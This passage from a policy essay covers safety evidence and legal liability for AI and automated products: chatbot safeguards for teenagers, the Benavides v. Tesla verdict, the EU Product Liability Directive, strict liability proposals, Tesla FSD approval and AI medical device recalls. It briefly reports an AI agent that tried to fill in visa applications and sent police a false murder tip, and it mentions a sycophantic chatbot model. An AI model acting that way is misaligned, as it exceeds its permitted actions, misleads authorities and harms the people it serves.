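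Another suit filed that day concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that he had no history of mental health problems. If that is true, OpenAI could not defend this case the way it has defended Raine's.

### Whether the corrections reduce harm

There seems to be no published evidence that any of the main safeguards has reduced injuries, and the evidence that they work as intended varies.

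ChatGPT's age estimation is supposed to give teenagers the safer settings even if they register as adults. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as middle-school homework. They also said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. The test covered only a small number of accounts, and OpenAI may need more than a week to classify a user, but a delay that long could leave a teenager in crisis without the safer settings.

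Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that most families do not understand or adopt parental controls. A teenager can also unlink their account from their parent's at any time. One control, which shuts ChatGPT down during hours the parent chooses, stopped working when testers changed the device's time zone.

Character.AI's limit on conversations with minors goes further, because it removes most of the exposure instead of trying to make each answer safer. The limit probably prevents some dependence on that app, but teenagers can move to a general chatbot, and Character.AI's figures don't measure how many did.

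OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a sycophantic model, but some users were attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model they had been using. A sudden retirement can therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect, even if they are better off a year later.

OpenAI has better evidence that ChatGPT gives fewer bad answers. But a fall in bad answers need not bring an equal fall in harm, especially for the heaviest users. Suppose that 2% of answers in sensitive conversations are bad and an update cuts this by 65%, to 0.7%. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance that a user gets at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of bad answers and n is the number of answers:

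| Answers the user receives | Chance of a bad one before the update | Chance after the update | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 3% | 64% |
| 200 | 98% | 75% | 23% |

The update still helps the heavy user, reducing the number of bad answers from four to between one and two. Whether that prevents an injury depends on whether the harm comes from a single terrible answer or builds up over several. Some harm may not involve bad answers, as when every reply is kind and accurate but the user gradually stops seeing friends. Injuries could also rise if more people began to confide in chatbots, even if the answers kept improving.

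A company could measure injuries by giving a safeguard to randomly chosen users first. Suppose that ten in 100,000 users die by suicide each year and the safeguard would prevent a fifth of those deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the company would need to follow about 3.5 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would need their consent and access to death records, and it would have to justify withholding the safeguard from half of them. Dependence and loneliness are much more common, so a trial measuring them would need only a few thousand volunteers, and a company could run it before launch.

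## Who pays, and who must approve a product first

Companies could measure many harms before launch, and the law affects how much it costs them if they don't. If a company has to pay for the injuries its product causes, its share of the harm (s in the release formula) rises, and longer testing becomes worthwhile. A government can also require an authority's approval before launch, which can prevent the first injury, but only if the authority thinks to look for the hazard. Liability can cover hazards that nobody predicted, though only after somebody has been hurt.

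### How legal claims treat a fault patched later

In the 19th century, Americans hurt by a product could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early 20th-century case about a car, changed this. After that case, an injured driver or pedestrian could sue the manufacturer for negligence.

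Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the court asks which tests a careful company would have run and what this one did with its test results. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. US courts apply that rule mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. A software fault is usually the same in every copy, which makes it a design defect. Most US courts judge a design defect by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, and a few require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that is not obvious, including one it discovers after the sale.

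| Claim | What the injured person must show | Effect of a patch issued after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | It does not excuse earlier carelessness, and a slow patch may be further carelessness |
| Design defect | The design's risks outweighed its benefits | It may suggest that a safer design was possible |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of the danger and did not tell users | It does not make up for a missing warning |
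| Strict liability | A defective product caused the harm | The company still pays for injuries that came before the patch |

US federal courts generally don't let a jury treat a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Courts can admit evidence of the repair if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible. The restriction does not cover repairs made before the injury. If a carmaker starts sending out a fix on 1 June and a driver who has not yet received it crashes on 10 June, the jury can hear about the fix.

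### Proof, disclaimers and arbitration

The injured person usually has to prove that the defect caused the harm. But the company holds the evidence, such as a car's data or a model's test results, and it may have replaced the model by the time of the trial. In the pending suits over ChatGPT, families also have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life. US claimants can demand internal documents before trial, and Sharkey values lawsuits partly because they reveal safety information that regulators lack. A settlement can end that process before the public learns much.

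Companies' terms of service often disclaim responsibility and send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Courts do not always enforce these terms, but users may have to spend months arguing about them before anyone considers their complaint about the product. Arbitration can also prevent later claimants from seeing the evidence. Bystanders are in a better position because they never agreed to the terms.

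Claimants may also have to show that an AI system is a product, since courts have traditionally judged services by the more lenient negligence standard. Sharkey argues that AI should count as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). They were bystanders, so no Tesla contract or warning could have protected them.

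Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* described the central question as how far companies must go to make products foolproof. The evidence included Tesla's marketing, such as a 2016 video in which the company told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla on 1 August 2025. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of them, or about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, as pending.

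The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict against Tesla would create a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a carmaker could defend a weak safeguard by pointing to equally weak ones in other companies' cars. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against the punitive damages on the grounds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

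The punitive award greatly changes Tesla's incentives by raising what it would pay from a third of the harm from this crash to almost twice the whole harm. The excess can offset what Tesla avoids paying for other crashes, since many victims never sue or cannot prove their case. If only one in six similar crashes led to such a verdict, Tesla would pay about as much as if it had paid a $43 million share in all six. However, US courts justify punitive damages by the defendant's conduct, so this calculation would not save the award on appeal.

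The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its software many times by then. A company deciding whether to launch next month may give little weight to a payment that far away. Legislators can also limit such payments. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek.

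### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. It covers software, including software supplied free of charge in the course of business, but exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

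The directive treats updates as part of the product. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A carmaker could therefore be liable for an update that makes its cars misread traffic lights, or for leaving a known danger unpatched. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective, so companies need not hold back improvements for fear of admitting a fault.

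An update that substantially modifies a product counts as putting it on the market again, as DataGuidance explains. Some products sold before 9 December may therefore come under the new rules after such an update.

The one defence relevant to early release is that manufacturers are not liable for a defect nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may remove this defence in some cases. The test is objective, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its own testers missed the defect. Google would struggle to use this defence for a dangerous answer drawn from a satirical web page, because testers already knew how to check for that kind of error.

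Several of the directive's rules make it easier to bring a claim. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability.

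The directive would also divide responsibility differently in a case like Benavides. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a third party, such as the driver, helped cause the damage. If the car was defective, Tesla could owe the victims all of their compensation rather than a third, though national law might let it recover some from the driver. Only a victim's own fault could reduce the amount.

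The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and some damage to property and data. It would not compensate someone for a false headline that harmed only their reputation. A chatbot user who became lonelier without developing a recognised condition would also have no claim under it.

### Arguments over strict liability for AI

Some American proposals go further and would make AI companies pay for harm without proof of carelessness or a defect. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries it causes. He links the idea's popularity to a series of incidents with AI agents. One of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder, and the company told the governments involved only months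 later.

Supporters of strict liability can point out that AI practice changes too quickly for a court to say which tests a careful company would have run. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to limit the size of a release. Suppose a feature still injures one user in a million after reasonable testing, and each injury costs $1 million. Under negligence law, the careful company pays nothing, however many people use the feature. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1 million if one million people use it and $100 million if 100 million do.

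Kahn warns that the rule could fail for the largest risks because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A disaster that does $10 trillion of damage would cost a $1 trillion company no more than one that does $1 trillion. Kahn also warns that the rule could curtail open-source AI, because some developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they had to pay for every misuse. And a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run their businesses itself.

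As the release formula implies, strict liability would also delay some worthwhile products. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, which is probably the main difficulty in cases of slow psychological harm. The case for strict liability is stronger for AI agents, because their actions usually leave a record.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

US carmakers do not need government approval before they sell a new model. Under self-certification, NHTSA sets the safety standards, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates vehicles that appear not to comply.

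That check can come late, as it did for Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA wants to know what data Tesla relied on and how far it had decided that certain standards did not apply to the car.

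Tesla may have good answers, since many of the standards assume a human driver and NHTSA is rewriting some of them, including rules on brake pedals and mirrors. But the agency says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. The audit covers the car's compliance with equipment rules, so even a favourable result would not show that the software drives safely.

### Type approval and FSD in Europe

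In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle or system before it goes on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) describes more than 400 requirements under UN Regulation 171, the international rule for systems that control a car while the driver supervises. The EU has a separate procedure, Article 39, for new technology that goes beyond existing rules.

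According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 18 months on its assessment. It did over 1,000 test runs, totalling more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD and compared the results with those from recent Teslas without it. This avoids a weakness of Tesla's American figures, which compared new Teslas with old cars from other makers. But the FSD data came from test vehicles, whose drivers were probably more alert than ordinary owners.

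By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available and had no "relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. Average American drivers would have about 23 major collisions over that distance, at the rate Tesla gives. The result is encouraging if RDW's term covers every major collision. The distance is too short to judge much about deaths, since average US drivers would have only about 0.16 deaths over it.

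Approval did not settle every safety question. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that in November RDW approved a reduction in how far the system may exceed the speed limit. On roads with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the system's maximum speed fell from 75 to 55. RDW had approved the higher margin after testing the system for a year and a half. The hazard was obvious, so RDW presumably knew of it and accepted it. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which describes the driver's role much better than the old name.

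Outsiders cannot fully check RDW's reasoning. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed, and RDW acknowledges that it withholds commercially sensitive information. When it approved FSD, RDW described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in its later explanation it described FSD as "at least as safe".

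The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to the approval within a week. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the planned expansion of Regulation 171, and raises concerns about hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts by itself.

Nearly a dozen other countries have accepted the Dutch approval, the most populous being Italy. Approval across the EU requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. A vote was possible then but not certain, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

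### What chatbot developers must show before release

Neither EU law nor the leading US state laws require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation. Those with the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI.

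*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, as Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, explains. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and grading exams. The duties for systems on the Act's main list of such uses now begin on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A chatbot for ordinary conversation usually doesn't count as high-risk, even if people confide in it about suicide.

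California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and update it every year. According to the law firm Steptoe, they must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation.

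A $1 million fine is small compared with the $10 million that each week of delay cost the hypothetical company in the release formula. The law also focuses on catastrophes, so a developer could comply without measuring sycophancy or emotional dependence.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The state enacted the amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have generally failed, while those closest to existing industry practice have become law. Such laws may stop companies from abandoning their current precautions, but they do little to make them test for longer.

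### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices offer some evidence on whether validation makes a difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, but most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but need not test it prospectively on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may also have had little testing.

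Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices, although a group with many new devices will tend to have early recalls.

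The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% range 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give hospitals more chances to find a fault.

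The researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for sales or for whether a device included hardware. They relied on public summaries, so some devices with no reported validation may have been validated. They also could not count software fixes that companies did not label as recalls. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

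A second study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These raw figures suggest that devices without a study were three times as likely to face a recall. After adjustment, the estimated recall rate for devices with missing information was 1.39 times as high, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Hardware was much more important. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of software-only devices.

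But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after sale. If poor validation causes such problems, which then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure, so the true effect of validation could be larger than their estimate. The true effect could also be smaller than Lee and colleagues' estimate, which did not account for hardware. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that watches its product carefully may recall it more often.

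### What approval costs

Approval delays good products as well as bad ones. Dutch drivers waited more than 18 months for FSD. Nobody has established whether FSD prevents crashes, so it is unclear whether the delay caused or prevented deaths. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public can identify the people harmed by a product that officials approved, but not the people whom a delayed product would have saved.

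A fixed approval cost favours large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, a carmaker that sells two million cars pays $10 a car, while a newcomer that sells 20,000 pays $1,000.

A software update can also make the tests behind an approval out of date. Tesla can send out updates without prior approval in the United States, but not in Europe (Electrek, 2026). Reviewing every update would delay repairs too. Waymo began installing its construction-zone fix eight days after deciding on a recall in June 2026. With a two-month review, its cars would have had to stay off freeways or keep driving with the fault. But a good review might have discovered that the fix was inadequate. An approval rule could reduce this conflict by letting a company switch off or restrict a dangerous feature at once and requiring review only for the replacement.

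### Staged permits, incident reports and agreed updates

Some regulators split approval into smaller decisions. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. The state can withdraw permission for one kind of driving, as it did with Waymo's freeway service in November 2026, and let the rest continue. This limits exposure to risk while evidence accumulates, but it works only if the regulator can tell when a company is ready for the next stage.

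Mandatory reports help with that decision. RDW normally requires a performance report on an approved system at least once a year, but has temporarily made Tesla report every month. If a fault appears just after an annual report, the authority might not learn of it for almost 12 months. Lee and colleagues propose a stronger version for medical devices: clearance would lapse, and the manufacturer could no longer sell the device, unless it supplied confirming evidence by a set date.

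Sharkey favours combining prior review with liability, as US law does for drugs. A drug company tests its product before approval and must keep watching for new risks afterwards, and lawsuits give it a reason to report them. She argues that liability can help produce the information regulators need before they can write good rules for AI.

The FDA can also approve some updates in advance. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results each must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The maker of a scan reader could, for example, retrain it on new images as long as it still found at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test and raised no more false alarms. A general chatbot would be harder to cover because the plan would have to name the harms to measure. A plan written by OpenAI before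 April 2025 would probably have left out sycophancy.
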